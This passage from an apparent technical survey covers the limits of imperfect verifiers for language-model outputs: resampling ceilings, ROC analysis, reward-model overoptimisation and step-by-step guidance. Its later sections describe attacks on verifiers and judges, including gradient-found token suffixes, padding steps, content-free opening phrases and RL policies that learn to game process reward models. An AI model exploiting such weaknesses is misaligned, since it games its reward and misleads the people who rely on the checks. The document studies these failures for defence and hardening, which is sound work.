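Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for computer programs. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each of a range of models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each. They used these tests as the verifier and HumanEval+, which adds many more tests for the same tasks, as the ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share of those from weaker models failed the extended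 tests. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could close the gap.

They then gave each accepted correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, with no penalty for computation. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. At high enough penalties the best limit was zero, so the user does better not to run the model at all.

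The optimum is so low because tasks differ in difficulty. On any one task, a late acceptance is as reliable as an early one, but a long series of rejections is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this, with values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The prover is right on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The verifier accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows what happens on each attempt if the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones.

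| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Verifier accepts a right program | Verifier accepts a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 17% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 3% | 15.2% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to produce a wrong program than a right one. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does more than about five times as much harm, even the first attempt has negative expected value.

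Adding more tests of the same kind does not necessarily make selection more accurate. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise, using tests written by a model to select among 64 candidate programs. Going from 5 tests to 30 reduced the rate of avoidable wrong choices only modestly on MBPP and hardly at all on HumanEval+, two sets of programming tasks. The paper attributes this to contaminated evidence, since a test written from a false premise will favour programs based on the same premise.

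### The ROC curve determines the limit

A verifier that gives scores can be made stricter by raising its threshold, so its ceiling is not fixed at a single $A$. How far a higher threshold raises the accuracy depends on the ROC curve, the plot of $T$ against $F$ as the threshold moves. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single problem, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on $p$ and this curve. For rejection sampling, accuracy is the formula for $A$ above, and the average number of draws is $1/(pT+(1-p)F)$. For best-of-N with $N\ge 2$,

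$$\text{accuracy}=1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1\big[(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F))\big]^{N-1}\,dF .$$

The bracket is the chance that a random candidate scores below the threshold corresponding to $F$. A wrong candidate wins if all $N-1$ others score lower, and the integral averages the chance of this over the wrong candidate's possible scores.

As the number of draws grows, the two methods approach the same limit. If the curve starts at the origin with slope $m$, the limit is

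$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)} .$$

The slope $m$ is how many times more likely a correct candidate is than an incorrect one to receive one of the very highest scores. With many draws, the winner always has one of these scores, so the verifier's behaviour at lower scores doesn't matter. If some correct candidates score higher than every incorrect one, the chance that the winner is correct approaches 100% as the number of draws grows.

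With few draws, accuracy depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the verifier rejects only the obviously bad candidates. A developer therefore can't predict the limit from results at low compute. The table below describes three made-up verifiers on a problem where 20% of candidates are right. Their ROC curves start at the origin and run in straight lines between the listed points.

| True acceptance rate when the false acceptance rate is | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
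|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 7% | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| Verifier B | 50% | 59% | 70% | 100% |
| Verifier C | 2% | 10% | 70% | 100% |

The curves are identical from a false acceptance rate of 10% upwards. The formulas give the following accuracies.

| Draws (average draws for rejection sampling) | Rejection sampling: A | B | C | Best-of-N: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
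| 2 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| 4 | 57% | 57% | 57% | 43% | 46% | 41% |
| 8 | 64% | 85% | 55% | 56% | 66% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 93% | 35% | 63% | 83% | 48% |
| 64 | 64% | 93% | 33% | 64% | 93% | 34% |

With rejection sampling, the three verifiers give the same results up to an average of 4.5 draws. After that, A stops improving, B continues to 93% and C loses most of its gains. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any scale. For any best-of-N results up to some $N$ from a verifier whose limit is below 100%, two other verifiers could match those results as closely as desired, yet one could end at 0% and the other at 100%.

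Verifier C gets worse because its curve is not concave. Its slope is 2 near the origin but 12 between false acceptance rates of 5% and 10%, so its highest scores are less reliable than the ones just below. If a curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, accuracy never falls as the number of draws grows. Rejection sampling is then also at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws, because it can stop early when it finds a good candidate and use the saved draws on runs that need more. Best-of-N is easier to use because the user fixes the number of draws in advance and can make them all in parallel.

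Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models, which generated solutions and scored them from 0 to 10. For a few questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they sampled 1,000 solutions per question, estimated the ROC curves and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same with every verifier for up to three candidates, then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier did as well as a 32-billion-parameter one at low compute, but a noticeable gap opened as the number of candidates grew.

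The slope that sets B's limit holds only up to a false acceptance rate of 1%. To measure it before deployment, a tester has to look at the top 1% of scores among wrong candidates, and a test with 100 wrong candidates contains about one such score. The total area under the curve, a common summary of verifier quality, determines the accuracy of best-of-2 exactly but not that of best-of-64, so it can't replace this measurement.

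### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Researchers saw such reversals well before there was a theory of them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) and trained some of the first outcome verifiers for mathematics on 100 sampled solutions per training problem. Picking the solution the verifier scored highest out of 100 improved results about as much as making the prover 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to decline. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a longer search was more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large prover, and took this as a sign that verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics.

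Dorner and colleagues' theorem implies that the curves for at least some of the problems weren't concave. If they had all been concave, accuracy would not have fallen on any problem, so the average could not have fallen. On the problems with non-concave curves, some of the highest-scored solutions must have been less reliable than solutions with slightly lower scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they selected the answers with the highest proxy scores and recorded their gold scores.

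They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers is from that of ordinary ones. For best-of-$n$ they used

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

and found that the average gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites later work that establishes the KL expression as an upper bound.)

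The gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. The gain is 1.18 with 100 candidates and 1.16 with 60,000. Best-of-$n$ approaches and passes the peak slowly because KL grows only logarithmically with $n$. In this example, a user who stops at 100 candidates loses very little of the gain and avoids most of the computation.

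Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were close to useless. Making the prover larger barely changed where the gold score peaked.

Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. A decline in the gold score requires noise with a different distribution, or errors that depend on properties of the answer.

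Their study didn't produce a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given prompt makes a share $q$ of them relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain is at most

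$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2qM)\}} .$$

The second term reflects the limited number of answers that the comparisons cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2qM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so a selector can do no better than pick the best of those $2qM$. The largest of $k$ normal variables is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$ above their mean. A well-chosen set of comparisons achieves this bound up to a constant factor.

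The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The data provide no further information to guide selection beyond that point, and continuing risks overoptimisation. More data raises the ceiling on the gain only slowly, because doubling the ceiling requires quadrupling the logarithm. If all answers are relevant, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about $8\times10^{12}$ to double it. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the results for both best-of-N and another method of optimisation.

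With newer systems, accuracy still sometimes rises and then falls as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this pattern for standard best-of-N on GSM8K, but accuracy kept rising with N when the scores of unusual candidates were lowered. To identify these candidates, a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and a large prediction error indicates that a candidate is unlike those answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that accuracy falls on some datasets and rises steadily on others. Stopping early improved accuracy and saved computation on the datasets where accuracy falls, but did not improve accuracy on the others. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged methods by how often the selected answer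 beats a comparison answer. Plain best-of-N was still vulnerable by this measure, but they give a variant that provably removes the problem.

A gentler approach is to pick a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a higher probability. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, where picking the highest-scoring of N candidates increasingly favoured actions with inflated scores as N grew. Random selection helped modestly, but no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task success.

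### Guiding a solution step by step

When solutions are long, even thousands of complete candidates may all contain a mistake, so the user may instead use a process verifier to select after every step. This gives the verifier many more chances to err.

Suppose that 20% of proposed steps are wrong, and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct steps and 5% of wrong ones. By the formula for $A$, 1.4% of accepted steps are wrong. If the errors are independent and one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong, 24% of 20-step solutions and 75% of 100-step solutions will be wrong. A guarantee for a whole solution, like the one for improving a weak prover with an online-learned verifier, therefore requires the error rate per step to shrink as solutions get longer.

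*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses verifiers that give numerical estimates. When answers are either right or wrong, the true value $V^*$ of a partial solution is the chance that the prover reaches a right answer by continuing from it. A user with exact values can build a solution step by step, choosing each step with probability proportional to the prover's probability for that step times the value of the resulting partial solution. This yields right answers in the same proportions as rejection sampling on complete solutions, often with far fewer draws.

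Small errors in the estimated values $\hat V$ build up. In one of their examples, the prover writes a string of $H$ letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and a string is right if it contains no c. For $H=100$, a random string is right about once in $4\times10^{17}$ attempts, so rejection sampling on complete strings is impractical. With exact values, step-by-step guidance never picks c and chooses a and b equally often. If $\hat V$ is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the guided sampler picks a 52.4% of the time. The average number of a's in a string of 100 letters then rises from 50 to 52.4, which is about half a standard deviation. In a string of 10,000 letters, it rises from 5,000 to 5,238, or nearly five standard deviations, and the sampler's distribution hardly overlaps with the correct one. In general, for a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the distance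 between the two distributions grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ until it approaches its maximum.

The strings in this example are all still correct, but they appear in the wrong proportions. In another example, the errors reduce quality. Each step is a 0 or a 1, with more reward for more 1s, and the ideal sampler picks 1 about 73% of the time. If the value estimates lag one step behind, they contain no information about the current choice, so the guided sampler picks 1 only half of the time. But the delayed estimate does show afterwards whether the last step was good, and a sampler that could go back could use it.

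Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, does go back. It moves at random on the tree of partial solutions. From the current partial solution $y$, it can add a step or delete the last one, with these weights:

- for adding a step $a$: the prover's probability of $a$, times $\hat V(y\text{ followed by }a)$
- for deleting the last step: $\hat V(y)$

(The theoretical version also stays where it is half of the time, for technical reasons.) In the example with letters, suppose the current string ends in *a*. The weights for deleting the last letter, adding *a* and adding *b* are then 1.1 : 0.55 : 0.5, so the sampler deletes 51% of the time. If the string ends in *b*, it deletes 49% of the time. The sampler adds *a* too often but also deletes it too often, and the two biases cancel in the long run.

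The cancellation is exact. If $\pi(y)$ is the prover's probability of writing the partial solution $y$, multiplying all the weights at $y$ by $\pi(y)$ makes the weight of each link in the tree the same from either end, equal to $\pi\hat V$ at the longer end. In such a random walk, the long-run share of time spent at any point is proportional to the total weight of its links. A complete solution has only one link, whose weight is the prover's probability of that solution times its final score. So if the final scores are exact, complete solutions appear in the right proportions whatever the errors at intermediate steps, which affect only how long the walk takes.

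The main theorem bounds that time under a uniform error model, in which

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{\hat V(y)}{V^*(y)}\;\le\;1+\varepsilon$$

for every partial solution $y$, and a reliable check gives the exact score of every complete one. After about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\ln(1/\delta)$ moves, up to logarithmic factors, the walk is at a complete solution with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$. Given that it is, its distribution is within $\delta$ of the correct one. If the walk stops at a partial solution, the user runs it again, which brings the total to roughly $H^3$ moves. A modified version needs roughly $H^2$.

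The error model is demanding because it requires the estimate to be zero whenever a partial solution can't lead to a right answer, since the true value is then zero. A process verifier that gives a dead end a positive value violates this condition, and the theorem no longer bounds how long the walk might spend there. A second theorem requires only that the ratio $\hat V/V^*$ and its inverse be close to 1 on average over correct solutions, and it doesn't need an exact final check. It requires on the order of $H^5$ moves and gives a weaker guarantee that, for most of the target distribution, VGB's probability of producing a solution is not too many times smaller than it should be. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that some more familiar conditions, such as a bound on the additive error of $\hat V$, are too weak for any efficient algorithm to succeed.

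In the VGB experiments, $\hat V$ was trained on completions sampled from the prover. On the task with letters, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than ordinary guidance, and its advantage grew with string length. It also balanced accuracy and variety well on strings of balanced brackets. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, the distribution of their lengths was closer to the correct one with VGB, while the mix of data types was about the same. Most of the improvements required more computation.

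Soundness depends mostly on the final check. If that check is exact, such as a proof checker or a complete test of a program, a flawed process verifier slows the search but does not cause wrong answers to be accepted. If the final check is also a learned verifier, VGB will produce the wrong answers that this verifier accepts, in proportion to their scores.

### Dividing a budget between sampling and verifying

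When every check is fallible, a user must divide a fixed budget between generating candidates and checking them. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is right, but the user must still find it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the chance of having a right answer among the candidates can keep rising long after the accuracy of the selected answer has levelled off. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces at least one right answer to 98% of the problems, but a majority vote over its answers is right on only about 43%.

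Iyengar's method, SPLIT, starts with a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 candidates per problem. It uses the pilot to estimate how problem difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs and how strongly repeated verdicts agree. It then predicts the success of each possible plan using the formula for $S_N$, extended to several provers and averaged over problems, and picks the plan with the highest prediction. On new problems in mathematics, science and programming, its choices fell 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

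Extra checking is not always worth the money, even when it is cheap. Suppose the user replaces one judge's verdict with a majority of $k$ verdicts, which changes the acceptance rates from $T_1$ and $F_1$ to $T_k$ and $F_k$. The ceiling $A$ then falls exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when voting raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar measured both factors using verdicts from eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, going from one verdict to nine multiplied acceptances of wrong answers by 1.05 and of right answers by 1.03. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote usually confirmed the mistake. The effect on overall success was close to zero, and the extra verdicts were wasted. On the science questions of GPQA, nine verdicts cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised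 true ones by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, this added 4.8 points to the success rate.

The best threshold also depends on the number of candidates. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an agent's single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Filtering these attempts through a verifier at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

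All of these plans depend on a pilot with the same prover. Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate of HumanEval's original tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from stronger models are more often right. Both findings can hold because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, the formula for $A$ would give 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

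If a verifier has an adjustable threshold, resetting it for each prover may be an easy fix for part of the problem. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 answers from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each prover so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as chance would produce. The larger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to reset, so a developer who switches to a stronger prover has to write better tests.

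## Attacks that search for false acceptances

An attack on a verifier is a deliberate search for false acceptances, rather than a selection among a prover's ordinary outputs. For a problem $x$, the attacker searches for members of $F_x$. If the verifier returns a score, the attacker looks for wrong outputs that score as high as possible.

Attacks need different kinds of access to the verifier:

- **Fixed edits** need no access. The attacker prepares a change in advance, such as a misleading phrase, and applies it to every output.
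- **Query attacks** need the verifier's verdicts or scores, which the attacker uses to choose the next attempt.
- **Gradient attacks** need the weights, from which the attacker can calculate which small changes to an output would raise its score fastest.
- **Policy training** rewards a prover with the verifier's score until the prover produces high-scoring outputs by itself. It needs only scores, but a great many of them.

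Feedback helps attackers even against ordinary software tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an attacker with a single attempt got a known-incorrect program repair past the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks. This rose to 28.5% when the attacker could revise its attempts.

### Three tests of process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried three of these attacks on two families of open process reward models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, and the last step's score is the solution's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, and the lowest step score is the solution's score.

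The first test used fixed edits, in which GPT-4o rewrote solutions from ProcessBench, sometimes changing only the style and sometimes breaking the logic. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
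| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style rightly had little effect on the scores. But both models missed many logical faults, and Qwen's scores barely fell when the question was missing. The effects also varied widely between solutions, which the averages don't show. For example, Qwen's score fell by almost the maximum for many solutions with an unsupported assumption but hardly changed for others. The paper's results for mismatched questions are inconsistent. Its plots show a typical fall of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen, but its averages show a larger fall for Qwen than for Skywork.

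In the second test, Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for a sequence of up to 100 tokens that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. They then added the same tokens to eight solutions from AIME 2025.

| Process reward model | 2024 problems, no tokens | 100 tokens | 2025 problems, no tokens | 100 tokens |
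|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The tokens optimised for Skywork-1.5B worked almost as well on new problems. Similar sequences also scored highly, so blocking the exact sequence would probably not stop the attack.

Qwen's lower score is weak evidence of robustness. The search ended below its starting score, so it failed to find even an addition that left the score unchanged. Such additions probably exist, because making solutions wordier lowered Qwen's score by only 0.01 on average. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the minimum step score is hard to optimise because raising one step's score pushes another's down. The attacks also placed the tokens at the end of the solution for Skywork, where they directly affect the last step's score, but before the solution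 for Qwen.

For the third test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME 2024 problems by reinforcement learning, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem.

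The model that resisted the gradient attack still failed completely against the trained policy. The gradient attack could only add tokens to a flawed solution, whereas the policy could leave out the solution. The policy's one-sentence output contains no wrong step, so a model that looks for the first error finds none. This is largely a specification error, and Balcan and colleagues' framework has the same gap.

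Skywork failed differently, by rewarding elaborate but wrong solutions. The average score it gave the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing but may not reflect better reasoning, because few answers were right. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had little effect in the first test, so that test alone would not have revealed this weakness.

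The policy was small and could hardly solve AIME problems to begin with. The experiment therefore shows that scores can rise without better reasoning, but it does not measure how much the same reward would harm a capable prover.

### Judges that accept almost empty answers

Language-model judges can fail in a similar way even when they see the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to write only short introductory phrases, and its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

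They then tested ten fixed responses on a range of judges: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six phrases in four languages that introduce a solution without giving one. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on five sets of questions. For comparison, the last column gives the highest false acceptance rate each judge could have on ordinary wrong answers, given its accuracy on VerifyBench's main set.

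| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Worst response and question set | Ordinary wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | at most 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | at most 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | at most 11.7% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | at most 39.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | at most 10.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | at most 64.7% |
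| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | at most 8.6% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | at most 11.1% |

Testing Qwen2.5-72B only on VerifyBench would not have revealed that it accepts two thirds of responses with no content. A policy in training can easily find such responses because they are short and many are common ways to begin an answer.

Common ways of improving a judge did not reliably reduce false acceptances. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false acceptance rate was low at 7 and 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt was more effective, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, though only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. One possible explanation is that the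 judge was solving the problem and comparing its own answer with the reference.

Zhao and colleagues also hardened a judge by training it further to reject known attacks. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled these fragments wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses. The resulting judge, Master-RM (last row of the table), agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

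### Automated search and hardening

Ten hand-picked responses cover only a few of the possible attacks. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automates the search. Its program collects short texts that a language model is likely to write in the response field, then keeps those that change the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". A policy could plausibly happen to write these texts during training, whereas gradient attacks often produce gibberish that no ordinary prover would write.

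In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, more than 90% of questions had at least one text in the pool that fooled the judge when it replaced the whole response. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the best single text worked on 32.7% of questions, the best 70 together on 71.0%, and all 936 on 99.85%. A prover with one attempt would succeed much less often than the pooled rates suggest, but one that can retry could approach them.

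The texts were less effective when they were added to a wrong answer than when they replaced it. Adding them succeeded 58.1% of the time against Omni-Judge, 27.5% against Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% against the other general-purpose judges tested, and never against Master-RM. Replacing the answer with them fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions, whereas the ten original responses had almost never fooled it.

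Filtering out suspicious text helps some judges much more than others. Many of the texts that fooled Omni-Judge contained formatting markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Removing all texts with such markers or other telltale words lowered its false acceptance rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered the rate for Qwen3-30B only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A one-word acknowledgement fooled that judge on 50% to 87% of questions, and a filter cannot block every ordinary word.

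Li and colleagues hardened three judges by training each on 10,000 examples, half of them right answers and half a mixture of attacks and ordinary wrong answers. They either drew the attack texts at random or gave equal weight to nine kinds of text. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one text outside the judge's training data produced a false acceptance. For the last column, they repeated the search with two other language models and tested the best hardened version of each judge on 3,954 new texts.

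| Judge | Not hardened | Random texts | Equal weight by kind | Best version, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.42% | 32.25% | 10.00% | 12.25% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 1.50% | 0.50% | 0.58% | 8.75% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.33% | 0.42% | 0.58% | 10.25% |

Hardening removed most of the weakness in Qwen3-30B, but a new search could still find failures. The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because a larger pool is more likely to contain a text that works. For Omni-Judge, the variety of training texts mattered more than their number. Training on 10 texts of different kinds reduced its false acceptance rate to 3.99%, but training on 50, mostly of two kinds, left it at 99.92%.

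The hardened Qwen3-30B also accepted fewer wrong outputs when used as a reward. Li and colleagues trained a small policy on MATH problems ten times with each version of the judge. The original judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs out of 8,000 in five of its runs. The hardened judge never did, and the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42. Most of the original judge's false acceptances were of empty outputs.

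Resistance to a fixed list of attacks did not predict what happened in training. General-Verifier had the best results in the static tests, where it wrongly accepted the attack texts on less than 4% of questions. Yet all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed, with false acceptances making up about half of the outputs. When a solution broke off before giving an answer, the judge supplied one and approved it. Static results can also depend on the test setup. Li and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of at most 0.02% for General-Verifier on Zhao and colleagues' ten responses, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions. The results differ possibly because Li and colleagues read the verdict from the first few words, although this judge normally writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

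### What a failed search certifies

A successful attack proves that $F_x$ is not empty, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker searched in the wrong place. Li and colleagues searched for texts that the hardened Qwen3-30B judge would be likely to write, and none of 807 candidates fooled it, but texts found with other models fooled it on about 10% of questions.

When a test finds no false acceptances, the 95% bound of $3/n$ covers only the distribution that the test outputs came from, so it doesn't help with outputs found by an attack. To say more, the developer needs either a proof about some kind of attack or a guarantee that the search covered all the possibilities.

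Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, provide a simple proof for padding, where the attacker adds high-scoring but useless steps to the end of a wrong solution. Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$ and a lowest score of $r_{\min}$. The attacker adds $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$ and a lowest score of $u_{\min}$. If the earlier scores stay the same, the average changes by

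$$\frac{k\bar r+m\bar u}{k+m}-\bar r=\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r),$$

so it rises whenever the new steps score above the old average. The lowest score becomes $\min(r_{\min},u_{\min})$, which cannot exceed $r_{\min}$.

A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.7. Adding six steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.85, enough to pass a threshold of 0.8, but the minimum stays at 0.1. An attacker can still raise the minimum by rewriting or deleting the worst step. The policy trained against Qwen's process reward model did something similar by writing no mathematical steps.

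Shihab and Afrin tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with correct solutions to 107 GSM8K problems. They searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the score. When the score was the mean of the step scores, they succeeded on about 17% of problems and found 44 edits, which raised the score by up to 0.294. When it was the minimum, they found only one. This does not contradict the proof, because their edits also replaced the final answer. On the harder problems of MATH-500, they found 41 edits that raised the mean and 19 that raised the minimum, but the largest gain was only 0.020 for the minimum, compared with 0.232 for the mean.

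Their search sorted attacks into 25 cells, made up of five kinds of edit at five sizes, and kept the strongest attack found in each cell. A developer might hope to certify the verifier by repairing it cell by cell. Let $g(c)$ be the largest score gain that any attack in cell $c$ can achieve after the repair. Suppose the developer has proved that $g(c)\le\varepsilon$ for a share $\rho$ of the cells, and that $g(c)\le U$ for the rest, with $U>\varepsilon$. Then

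$$\text{average of } g\;\le\;\rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\,U,\qquad \text{share of cells with } g>\varepsilon\;\le\;1-\rho,\qquad \max_c g(c)\;\le\;U .$$

The first two bounds improve with coverage, but the third doesn't. If every cell starts with a gain of 1 and the developer completely repairs 24 of the 25, the average falls to 0.04 but the maximum stays at 1. A prover that can choose its attack will use the remaining cell. So no formula can turn a coverage percentage below 100% into a useful worst-case bound.

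To illustrate how coverage relates to the worst case under an ideal repair, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial landscape of 576 cells with known gains, the largest of which was 1. They ran their search on it and set the gain to 0.0167 in every cell the search reached. They did not test a real process reward model in this example.

| Attacks tried | Share of cells covered | Largest remaining gain |
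|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not lower the largest gain. At 96% coverage, the largest gain was 0.616, whereas it would have been about 0.04 if it had shrunk in proportion to the uncovered share.

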